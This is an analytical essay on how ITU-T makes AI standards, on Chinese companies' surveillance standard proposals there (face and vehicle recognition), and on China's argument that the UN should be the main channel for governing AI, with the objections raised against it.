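# China at the ITU and its case for governing AI through the United Nations

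## How international AI standards are made and what force they have

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. States founded it in 1865 to link their telegraph lines, and its standardization sector, ITU-T, now writes technical standards for networks, video and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies had proposed standards there for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. The Chinese government argues that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. It also proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in July 2026.

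Commentary on China often conflates three claims: that Chinese firms are active at the ITU, that the ITU should lead on AI standards, and that the UN should lead on AI governance. Any one of them can be true while the others are false. How much they matter depends on how standards are made and what happens to people who ignore them.

### Why a voluntary standard can matter

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different makers do the same thing in the same way. It might set the shape of a plug, the format of a video file or the fields in a database of faces. ITU-T calls its finished standards Recommendations, and following them is voluntary. Under the rules of procedure that the ITU (2022) adopted in Geneva, a Recommendation may give guidance, describe a preferred method for a task or recommend procedures for a particular application.

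Many people follow such texts anyway, most obviously for compatibility. If most cameras send their images in one format, a manufacturer that picks another will struggle to sell to anyone who already owns a system. A company benefits even more if the standard includes its patented technique, because everyone who applies the standard then needs a licence. The ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a patent policy and ask participants to disclose such patents early.

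Public buyers also put pressure on suppliers to follow standards. A city comparing bids for a camera network will find it easier to cite a published standard than to write its own specification, and suppliers must then meet that standard to sell to the city. The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement requires its parties to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist.

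Legislators can go further and write a standard into law, or attach a legal advantage to following it. The European Union's AI Act does the latter by requiring regulators to presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the European standards written for them. The European committees that draft those standards can adopt ISO and IEC texts. The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty among the ITU's members, also refer to some ITU Recommendations but do not give them the treaty's legal status.

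Trade law also gives international standards some force. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. In 2002 the EU lost a case brought by Peru over a rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard allowed others. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more readily to a facial-recognition camera than to an AI service sold over the internet. It also doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international. The ITU, ISO and IEC are the usual candidates, which is one reason companies care which body approves a standard.

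### From a contribution to a Recommendation

Every four years, an assembly of ITU-T's members sets up study groups, the committees that do the technical work, and assigns them topics, which the ITU calls Questions. The members are states and "sector members", which are mostly companies. TelecomTV's *ITU lays 'solid foundation for our digital future' at WTSA-24* (2024) put the ITU's membership at 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

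Work on a standard starts with a contribution, a document in which a member proposes a new standard or a change to a draft. A company can file one without going through its government. If the meeting accepts the idea, it opens a work item with a scope, an editor and a target date. Draft working methods that the ITU (2026) circulated in January require at least two members to support a new work item and commit experts to it. That requirement is low compared with the four supporters a new Question normally needs, but the previous edition, from 2019, had no rule on supporters, according to a proposal submitted to the ITU's advisory group on standardization.

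In January 2026 the advisory group split over whether the two supporters of a proposed standard should come from different countries. According to the ITU's *Draft Report of RG-WM meeting "Working Methods"* (2026), China, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Nigeria wanted any two members to suffice, as did Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Sweden, together with Apple, Broadcom, Ericsson and Nokia, wanted two countries, arguing that the ITU exists to make international standards. The meeting kept the looser wording as a compromise and invited those who wanted two countries to object during the consultation of member states. Under that wording, two companies from one country could start work on a standard by themselves if the meeting considering their proposal agrees. The group can next approve the text at its meeting listed on the ITU's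 calendar for 11 to 15 January 2027.

Drafting then falls to a rapporteur, who leads the work on a Question, and an editor, who prepares the text. They normally work from members' written contributions. Company staff often hold these posts. In the group that argued over supporters, the chair worked for Ericsson, the editor for Orange and one of the two associate rapporteurs for China Telecom. A rapporteur has considerable influence over the wording but cannot approve it.

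A draft then follows one of two approval routes. Drafts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs or telephone numbering, go by default to the traditional approval process, as do drafts whose scope is in doubt. Other drafts go by default to the fast "alternative approval process". The states and companies present can move a draft from one route to the other by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the states vote. They might argue at length over which route suits a standard for recognising faces in a crowd.

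In the fast route, the study group or one of its working parties first consents to the draft, meaning it judges the text mature. The director of the ITU-T secretariat then posts it for a four-week "last call", during which any state or sector member may comment. If nobody raises more than a typing error, the Recommendation is approved. Otherwise, either experts try to resolve the comments and the revised text is posted for another three weeks, or the draft goes straight to a study group meeting. If the revised text still draws comments, it also goes to a meeting.

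Participants at that meeting first try to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If they can't, the draft passes unless more than one of the states present opposes it after consulting their companies in the room, according to a working text of the procedure (ITU, 2023). A company can therefore slow a draft down and force a discussion of it, but stopping it at the end takes two governments. A single state can, however, take the draft out of the fast procedure at that meeting by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications. The edition now in force, which the ITU approved in January 2024, left the process unchanged (ITU, 2024).

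The ITU approves most standards this way. According to its *Standards approval*, approval takes two months on average and at least about five weeks, whereas approval and publication took about four years in the mid-1990s.

Under the traditional route, the director announces the planned approval at least three months before the meeting and asks the member states whether the study group may consider the draft. Only states may reply, and the draft goes forward if 70 per cent of the replies are favourable or if none arrive. At the meeting the state delegations decide, and any one of them can block the text. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain, attach a reservation, or ask for up to four more weeks. If the study group cannot agree, it can pass the matter to the assembly held every four years, where states may vote.

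A Recommendation has the same status whichever route it took. Both routes treat silence as assent, so approval of a Chinese proposal shows that the text survived any objections from those paying attention, but not that many governments wanted it or even read it.

### The ITU beside other standards bodies

The ITU competes with other standards bodies, some of which have more standing with industry on AI. ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. Some members are government agencies, like China's, and others are private, like the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The two federations write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, set up in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, and auditors certify companies against it. Huawei can submit proposals to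 the ITU in its own name, but in SC 42 its engineers work through a national body, which casts the vote.

Three other organisations have closer ties to engineers and firms. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols, and 3GPP writes the specifications for mobile networks.

| Body | Who takes part | How a standard passes | Cost of taking part | AI work |
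|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | States, companies, universities | No objection in last call, or at most one state opposed; on the traditional route, no state opposed | Full company membership normally from 31,800 Swiss francs a year | Over 470 standards published or in development across the ITU |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies and the experts they appoint | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | National bodies pay dues; charges to experts vary by country | Several dozen standards, all on AI |
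| IEEE | Individuals or companies, depending on the project | 75 per cent approval in a ballot | Modest for individuals, higher for companies | Standards on ethics and transparency, among others |
| IETF | Any individual; no formal membership | "Rough consensus", without formal votes | Mailing lists are free; meetings charge a fee | Signals by which websites can state preferences on AI use of their content |
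| 3GPP | Companies, through seven regional or national partner bodies | Consensus or, failing that, 71 per cent of votes cast | Dues to a partner body | AI in mobile networks |

The fee is seldom the largest cost. Standards work takes years of skilled people's time, and at the ITU it also requires paying for travel, because only those physically present can take part in formal decisions at plenary sessions. Large companies and rich states can send more people. South Africa complained in January 2026 that the in-person rule limits what developing countries can do, and it asked for online participation. According to the ITU draft report, most members sympathised but pointed to policy set by higher ITU bodies.

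The counts in the last column also need care. The figure of 470 comes from the ITU (2025) itself and includes drafts as well as finished standards. The ITU's own examples tend to be about AI in particular settings, such as network management, smart cities and broadcasting, or about the greenhouse gas emissions of AI systems. The count is evidence of activity, but it is little evidence of how many products follow the standards, and even less of whether the ITU is the right place to set rules for the most capable AI models.

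### Multilateral or multistakeholder?

Diplomats call a process multilateral when governments decide, and multistakeholder when governments decide together with companies, engineers and civil society. The ITU usually gets the first label and the IETF the second. (The IETF is really an extreme case, since governments as such have no seat there at all.)

ITU-T is multilateral when a matter is contested, but otherwise it resembles an industry consortium. Companies propose work, supply editors, write most of the text in practice and comment in last call on the same terms as states. The ITU's standards-approval page says the fast route gives companies and states "equal opportunities" in approving technical standards. That is a fair description of the comment period but not of the last step, where a lone company can be overruled but two states together cannot. On the traditional route, companies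 have no say in the formal consultation or the final decision. Few civil society groups take part on either route, because an advocacy group must normally pay to become a member or find a place on a national delegation.

Neither "multilateral" nor "multistakeholder" describes ISO and IEC well. Countries vote through national standards bodies, which may be private, and companies do much of the drafting. The alternatives to the ITU therefore differ in how they work, which is obscured when the choice is presented as one between the UN and "the multistakeholder model".

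### Cooperation between the ITU, ISO and IEC

The three bodies have long published some standards as common texts, and they have begun to coordinate more visibly on AI. They held the first International AI Standards Summit alongside the ITU-T assembly in New Delhi in October 2024 and the second in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reported more than 300 participants from 65 countries at the Seoul summit.

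In Seoul the three bodies issued a joint statement with four commitments. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), one is to bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards work, meaning a technology's effects on people as well as its engineering. Another is to deepen understanding of how standards affect human rights. This commitment is directly relevant to surveillance, but it is a promise about how the bodies will work and adds no human-rights test to the approval procedure described above.

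Their more practical joint product is the AI Standards Exchange Database, which they launched in Geneva in July 2025. At launch it held more than 700 standards from the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and IETF, according to the ITU's *Building the AI future for all* (2025). It is meant to show developers of standards what others have already written and to help users find related standards. It cannot stop two committees from writing the same standard, which the ITU has trouble preventing even among its own groups. The ITU's document register shows that in October 2026 its study group on smart cities sent the advisory group a note of concern that a proposed group on AI and energy would overlap with the smart cities group's work. Less than three weeks later, the study group on climate and the environment filed its notice of the new group.

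## Chinese companies' surveillance standards at the ITU

In December 2019, the Financial Times reported on leaked documents containing proposals that covered facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* listed the firms the Financial Times had named: ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker; Dahua, a security camera maker; and China Telecom, a state-owned operator. Segal (2019) noted in *Cyber Week Review* that the United States had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua over national security concerns.

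Most of the criticism concerned a draft standard for facial recognition. According to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019), the proposals suggested that police could use the technology, employers could monitor staff with it and operators could pick out particular people in a crowd. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reported that the draft also required systems to store a person's race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. Critics said this was policy written as a technical specification. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a free-expression group, said that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present".

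The ITU had already accepted one of the proposals in the story. This was a June 2019 standard for smart street lights from ZTE and China Mobile, with an option to add video monitoring to the lampposts. A source close to the ITU told the newspaper that the standard closely matched ZTE's own product, Smart Street 2.0.

### What happened to the face-recognition draft

According to ITU records, China Telecom proposed a standard on requirements for face recognition systems in September 2017, two years before the leak. The ITU's work-programme entry, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), dates from that November.

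The fullest account of the draft is in *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a study from DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats. A system following the draft would extract facial features from pictures and video, store them for searching and match faces. It could compare two images, check one image against a library, or check every image in one library against every image in another. With the last method, an operator could check everyone a camera had filmed against a whole watch list. The suggested uses included finding suspects, checking in hotel guests and tracing the movements of people who often appeared at certain spots in a shopping mall.

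European critics objected that sorting people by race, age or skin colour invites discrimination, and that the text did not clearly forbid the sale of biometric data. They also thought legislators, not engineers, should decide when police may use facial recognition. Some suspected that the proposers chose a study group on multimedia to avoid attention. Others replied that the group had worked on video surveillance for years, so facial recognition was a natural next topic.

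Several states argued that the draft had policy implications, so the study group moved it from the fast approval route to the traditional one in March 2020 and confirmed the move in June. Any one state could then block the draft. In April 2021, 19 European states and the European Union proposed that the group drop it, and the group agreed that month to stop work.

### The standards that passed

The face-recognition draft was unusual in failing so publicly. *Geopolitics of digital standards* found 33 work items with "surveillance" in their titles on ITU-T's agenda in the study period that began in 2017. Editors from Chinese companies, universities and other bodies led them. By November 2021, ITU-T had approved 15 and dropped two, and it was still working on the other 16. The count leaves out relevant texts with other titles and doesn't show how much other members changed the editors' wording.

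European governments stopped a detailed standard for face recognition, but some of the texts the ITU approved cover much of the same material. A 2019 Recommendation on "big data enhanced" surveillance describes a user who submits a picture of a target person and searches large volumes of video for similar faces, clothing or bodies. Another from that year lists face identification as an optional function of a surveillance system.

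In December 2022 the ITU also published *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance cameras* (2022), apparently the final version of a draft on 5G cameras that had described identifying drivers. Another ITU (2022) text from that month grades "intelligent" cameras on tasks such as detecting targets, extracting their features and identifying behaviour. A third text, *Requirements and architecture of an algorithm-training system for intelligent video surveillance* (2022), covers training the software.

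### A worked example: recognising vehicles

This work can move slowly. In June 2018, China Telecom, ZTE and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed a text on recognising vehicles in surveillance video, which the ITU later adopted as Recommendation F.743.36. Two of its three editors, Doudou Hu and Yuan Zhang, also edited the face-recognition draft.

The ITU's work-programme entry, *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), marks the item as low priority. It lists no new draft between October 2019 and August 2022, a period that included the dispute over facial recognition and the worst of the pandemic. Work then resumed, and the study group consented to the text under the fast procedure on 17 October 2025. The adopted Recommendation is dated December 2025, about seven and a half years after the proposal.

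According to the ITU's summary (2025), the text sets requirements for function, service, performance and data security, and describes typical uses. It is meant as a reference for people building such systems in transport, public security and "smart city governance". The public-security use is close to what made the face draft controversial, because where the police can look up a number plate in a register, recognising a car often amounts to recognising its owner. This draft nevertheless stayed on the fast route. A year earlier, the ITU had put a video-surveillance platform for power grids on the traditional route, so the choice seems to depend a good deal on who is paying attention.

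Neither the summary nor the work-programme entry names a law, tender or product that uses the Recommendation. The Recommendation is only a year old, so this is weak evidence either way.

### From a Recommendation to a camera on the street

The 2019 story reflected a fear that Chinese firms would draft standards, the ITU would approve them, and developing countries would adopt them, with the result that Chinese vendors would win sales and surveillance would spread further than it otherwise would. ITU records document the drafting and, for a good share of the texts, the approval. The evidence that this leads to adoption, sales and wider surveillance is much weaker.

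The claim that developing countries adopt the standards rests mostly on expert opinion. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with what China and the ITU put forward because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. This is plausible, but neither Biometric Update nor Engadget, which both relayed the story, names a country whose law or tender cites an ITU surveillance standard. Such a citation would be better evidence than general statements about Africa.

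Chinese companies were selling surveillance technology abroad before the ITU had a face-recognition standard, which weakens the link from standards to sales. By 2019, when the face-recognition draft was still under discussion, they were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, according to a Carnegie Endowment figure in PYMNTS's *Leaked Documents Show UN Facial ID Tenets Framed By China*. Uganda had bought Huawei cameras with facial recognition. In January 2019, according to SHARE Foundation's *Beyond the Face* (2024), Serbia's interior minister announced on television that the ministry was working with Huawei to put thousands of such cameras in Belgrade. These buyers did not need an ITU standard for face recognition and never got one, though a standard might still help a vendor keep customers who want compatible equipment.

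Chinese specifications can also spread without the ITU. In *Cooperation and contestation*, Fuchs counted 44 bilateral standards agreements between China and 36 states by the end of 2021. A country that buys a complete Chinese system also largely adopts its specifications, even if no committee has approved them.

It is even harder to establish whether surveillance then spreads further, because a buyer who ignored the ITU could choose from many other standards. ISO and IEC published one on biometrics in video surveillance in 2019, and their joint committee on biometrics has adopted more than 100 standards. ONVIF, an industry forum, publishes the interfaces that let cameras from different makers work together. Domestic politics also affects whether surveillance spreads. SHARE Foundation and its allies spent nearly five years opposing face recognition in Belgrade. That dispute was over local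 law, and ITU procedure would have been little help.

Defenders of the Chinese firms reply that companies everywhere use standards to win markets. They are largely right about the motive, and ITU-T is fairly open about it. The mandate of its surveillance group, *Intelligent visual systems and services*, justifies the work partly with a forecast that the market would grow from about $37 billion in 2018 to $68 billion in 2023, and states that "the potential market is huge".

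However, the Chinese state pushes standards work harder than most. *Geopolitics of digital standards* cites reports of annual stipends of up to a million yuan, about $155,000, for companies that lead work in major standards bodies. Some incentives reportedly reward proposals regardless of their quality or whether they are adopted. China's industry ministry also aimed to lead more than 100 international standards projects in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) analysed comments from US industry and found that more than half of the commenters believed China's political system encourages more participation than the market alone would.

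The reply about markets also does not answer the human-rights objection. If a standard calls for recording skin colour, it matters little whether the firm that wrote it wanted money, or whether an American firm would have written the same thing.

### Does China control the ITU?

Chinese participation in ITU-T is very large. *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation* (Klotz, 2023) compiles almost 50,000 contributions to ITU standards work between 2000 and 2022, from more than 800 governments, companies and other participants. The Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom stood out as drivers of the work on transport and access networks, future networks and cloud computing. An earlier review, cited in *Geopolitics of digital standards*, counted 3,021 Chinese contributions to three study groups from 2009 to 2020, against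 2,164 from South Korea, the next most active country.

Leadership posts have shifted just as much. In the 2001 to 2004 study period, Chinese entities held one vice-chair and three rapporteur posts, while American ones held 22 chairs and vice-chairs and 60 rapporteur posts. By 2021, Chinese entities held 25 chairs and vice-chairs and 89 rapporteur posts, while American ones held 5 and 16. This is partly because Western companies reportedly reduced their participation, which left room for others.

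The same study counted posts at other standards bodies, where China's position in 2021 was much weaker:

| Post, 2021 | China | Leading or next country |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T rapporteurs | 29%, first | South Korea, 13% |
| ITU-T study group chairs | 2 of 11, level with Japan | None held more |
| ISO committee secretariats | About 9%, sixth | Germany, 17% |
| ISO secretariats on digital subjects | 7% | United States, 24% |
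| IEC committee secretariats | 5.7%, seventh | Germany, 18.6% |
| IETF working group chairs | 3% | United States, 56% |

China took part in 732 ISO committees, more than any other country, but ran few of them. This pattern fits the complaint that Chinese firms find the ITU more welcoming, but it would fit equally well if Western firms had kept their old posts at ISO and lost interest in the ITU.

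Controlling the ITU would require getting a text approved against serious opposition, as well as holding rapporteur posts, and the best-known attempt to get one approved failed. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked ITU-T's advisory group to consider designing a new network with a new set of protocols. Huawei called it "New IP", after the Internet Protocol, the rules for directing data across the internet.

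Critics said that the proposal duplicated the IETF's work and would not be compatible with the existing internet. They also feared for users' privacy, because equipment along the route might be able to see what each user was doing. Huawei denied that the plan was about control and said that a proposed "shut-off" function was meant to stop attacks that flood a network with traffic. Huawei and others then asked two study groups to take up four related Questions, and neither group could agree to do so. The original proposal went no further, but parts of the idea have resurfaced, including in a "polymorphic network" proposed at ITU-T in March 2021.

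All this happened while Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was the ITU's secretary-general, a post he held from 2015 to 2022 after eight years as deputy and eight as head of the ITU-T secretariat. Zhao was not always neutral. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* says that he praised Huawei and accused the United States of a "loser's attitude" in opposing the company's 5G equipment. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* says that he deepened the ITU's ties with Beijing, endorsed China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and hired more Chinese staff. But a secretary-general cannot approve a Recommendation, and both New IP and the face-recognition draft failed during Zhao's tenure.

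Better evidence of improper pressure comes from elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that officials had told Chinese delegates in at least two telecoms standards meetings to vote for a Huawei proposal whatever its technical merit, according to TelecomTV's *New report claims Beijing tries to "manipulate" the ITU*. If so, Beijing was treating company engineers as a voting bloc. The tactic is less useful in ITU-T's approval process, where states make the final decision.

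### Washington's complaint and the Doha conference

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance had influenced international work on AI governance. It listed the ITU among the bodies concerned, alongside the UN, the OECD and others, and told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in such bodies to counter authoritarian influence. The administration was right about what the companies were attempting, but it gave no examples. Work on the face-recognition draft had ended four years earlier, and the vehicle standard, then three months from consent, would have been a more current example.

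America's position at the top of the ITU is strong. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Zhao as secretary-general in 2023. Pham reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that the member states re-elected her at their conference in Doha in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes. A majority that large must have included most of the developing countries that supposedly follow China's lead at the ITU. Those countries may well see no conflict between backing an American secretary-general and buying Chinese cameras.

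The Doha meeting was a plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, which elects the leadership and sets strategy and finances for four years. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) gave its dates as 9 to 27 November. China stood for another term on the Council, which oversees the organisation between conferences but does not approve technical standards. In its campaign brochure, China (2026) called itself the ITU's fifth-largest contributor and said that more than 140 Chinese members took part in the organisation's work. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted 86 Chinese members in 2021, against 118 American ones, so Chinese membership has grown quickly if the two counts are comparable.

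*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 179 participating states agreed on priorities for AI, network resilience, connectivity and space communications. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that they agreed to advance AI standards, while the closing announcement left open questions about the ITU's role in governing the internet. The agreement gives the study groups reason to take on more AI work, which Chinese companies are well placed to supply, but it does not require anyone to bring that work to the ITU rather than to ISO or IEC.

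## Beijing's argument that the UN should be the main channel

When Chinese diplomats call the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, they mean the whole UN system, of which the ITU is one agency. Lately they have also meant two bodies in particular, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The texts behind the phrase are less definite than its frequent repetition suggests.

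### How the position developed

China first set out its position in full in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which President Xi Jinping announced that October. In it, China objected to "exclusive groups" formed to hold back other countries' AI and to "unilateral coercive measures", its usual phrase for sanctions and export controls. It also asked for a greater voice for developing countries, and for decisions by consensus that respect differences in national policy. Zhang, China's ambassador, then asked the UN to circulate the text to the General Assembly in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The UN did so, which made the text a UN document but did not mean that other states had agreed to it.

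In the Initiative, China supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution" to govern AI. This passage does not use the words "main channel", and it leaves open whether the institution itself would belong to the UN and what powers it would have.

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that China sponsored, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and regulate AI. The resolution encouraged richer members to train people, share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It excluded military uses and created no new body. One paragraph gives the UN "a central and coordinating role" in international development cooperation, but not in AI governance.

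The resolution had American support and more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It refers repeatedly to human rights, a term that appears in neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan. China presumably accepted this language to get a text that nearly everyone could support.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out of a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Point 11 concerns the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN members adopted in 2024. There, China proposed taking the UN as the "main channel", helping developing countries close the digital divide, and building a "multilateral global digital governance system" that respects national sovereignty. China also backed the two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly approved a month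 later.

That September the deputy foreign minister broadened the claim. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) supported the UN as the main channel "in global AI governance" and listed five principles: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. The same month, the leaders of nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security group, went further. They backed the UN's central role in AI "decision-making", subject to members' own priorities and laws, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The nine included China, Russia and Iran, but not India.

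Chinese officials continued this theme in 2026. An envoy in Vienna used the phrase at an energy forum in April (China Daily, *Envoy*, 2026). In Geneva in July, Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). On 31 July Fu Cong, China's ambassador in New York, called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" (China Daily, 2026). In October China released the "Xiong'an Vision", which again called for UN-centred regulation, according to Mills (*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026).

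In all of its own statements, China defends sovereignty, calls for help for developing countries and opposes technology barriers. Its 2023 idea of an institution to govern AI has faded. The two UN bodies that China now supports cannot make binding rules, and it has pursued a new organisation, WAICO, separately. China did not specify in any of the texts quoted here which decisions the UN should take or how to enforce them.

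### Why a UN lead would not put the ITU in charge of standards

The 2025 Action Plan covers standards in point 8, separately from the passage on the UN in point 11. In point 8, China supported the ITU, ISO and IEC, of which only the ITU is a UN agency. It also called for more dialogue among national standards bodies and stressed the role of industry in writing and revising standards faster. This suggests that China did not want the ITU to take over AI standards.

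Governing AI is also a different kind of job from writing technical standards for it. Governing includes deciding whether police may search a crowd for a face, or who answers for the damage when a system fails. A standard specifies how a system stores the image or how a laboratory measures the system's error rate. Governments already divide the work this way for cars. They agree vehicle regulations in a UN forum in Geneva, and those regulations rely on ISO specifications for parts such as child-seat anchorages. Someone could therefore accept China's whole case for the UN and still want ISO and IEC to write the standards, or could want the ITU to standardise camera interfaces while opposing any UN role in regulating AI.

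Chinese officials sometimes treat AI governance and technical standards as one subject. After describing the UN as the main channel, Ma offered to align "governance rules and technical standards" with other countries, but did not name a body to write them. The ITU also has a role in the new UN dialogue, where it leads the joint secretariat with UNESCO, as the Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, noted in its statement there. But organising a meeting about AI policy does not give the ITU authority over standards.

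### The argument and its objections

Ma's speech contains most of the reasoning. Put in order, with the steps that Chinese officials usually leave unstated, it runs as follows:

1. AI affects every country.
2. Those whom a technology affects should have a say in how it is governed.
3. Only the UN includes nearly all states as equals.
4. Smaller groups leave most states out. Examples are the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.
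5. Each state may choose its own path in developing and regulating AI.

The conclusion is that the UN should be the main channel.

Few people dispute that AI affects every country, but very few countries control the technology. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's first report, as cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). A deal between those two governments could do more about the dangers of the most capable models than a resolution by all 193 UN members. The counterargument is that such a deal would serve the two countries that made it, and that a country has more reason to want a say in how AI is governed if it depends on AI it neither builds nor controls. Both points seem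 right, but the case for a two-country deal is strongest on frontier safety and weakest on access to the technology.

**Those affected should have a say.** In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, so equality among states does not amount to equality among people. Defenders of this system can answer that nobody has found a weighting that large and small states would both accept. Weighting votes by population would give India and China about a third of the total between them, and Western critics of the UN would be unlikely to prefer that.

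Citizens may also need protection from their own government's use of AI. Giving seats to people from outside government would help, and point 13 of the Action Plan endorses a "multi-stakeholder governance model". But it lists companies, think tanks and researchers, and leaves out rights groups.

**Only the UN includes nearly all states as equals.** This is true of its membership, but a forum that includes everyone can still be slow or ill-informed. A UN advisory body recommended the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, and the dialogue first met 22 months later, in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel reported that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled at least three times between the recommendation and the first meeting. The Institute for Advanced Study (2023) had advised the UN that no single institution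 could "solve" AI governance and that any framework had to be nimble.

The UN has a better answer to doubts about its expertise than to doubts about its speed. The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate. They decided not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's standing but leaves the hard choices to governments. The panel's independence is also open to challenge. Ukraine abstained on the appointments because, it said, Russia's nominee helped run a state-owned bank.

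**Smaller groups leave most states out.** The same UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives, according to Mills. But small groups let like-minded governments agree on something specific. The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019, and Brazil and five other non-members signed up at the same time. China's complaint in 2023 was narrower than this premise. It opposed groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", which describes a coalition restricting chip exports much better than the OECD principles. China also works through limited groups itself, including the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. The natural reply is that "main" does not mean "only", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has presented the dialogue as a complement to the OECD and the G7. On that reading, the premise supports a universal forum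 alongside the smaller ones, but not one with authority over them.

The fifth premise in Beijing's argument is that each state may choose its own path. The critics' case is strongest here. If international rules must respect differences in national policy, a government that films and identifies its own citizens can call that a national choice. A UN ban on mass biometric surveillance would then violate the principle on which China wants the UN to lead. China can reply that the UN Charter protects sovereignty, that democracies invoke it too, and that small states need it against pressure from large ones. This reply is fair but incomplete, because UN membership also comes with human-rights commitments. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty that protects privacy, in 1998 but has never ratified it. The premise also weakens the conclusion that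 the UN should be the main channel, because the UN has less to govern when states decide more for themselves.

Another objection concerns China's motives. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes UN-based governance as a chance for the Chinese Communist Party to reduce America's lead and gain goodwill. Rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence, and developing countries, many of which have close ties to Beijing, hold most of the votes. All this is likely, but it doesn't make any premise of Beijing's argument false. The American secretary-general's landslide at the ITU also showed that those countries don't vote as a Chinese bloc. And most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, which limits what a majority there can achieve.

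The argument is missing the premise that inclusion matters more than speed, expertise or shared values. Someone who accepts that premise will find China's conclusion reasonable for most of AI policy. Without it, the five premises show only that every government should be heard in some forum, which most critics of China already accept.

### Where governments and rights groups stand

The United States opposes making the UN the main channel for governing AI. At the UN in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. CSIS attributes this position to fears that such governance would slow innovation and hinder the spread of American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over it. Kratsios repeated this position at a summit in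 New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

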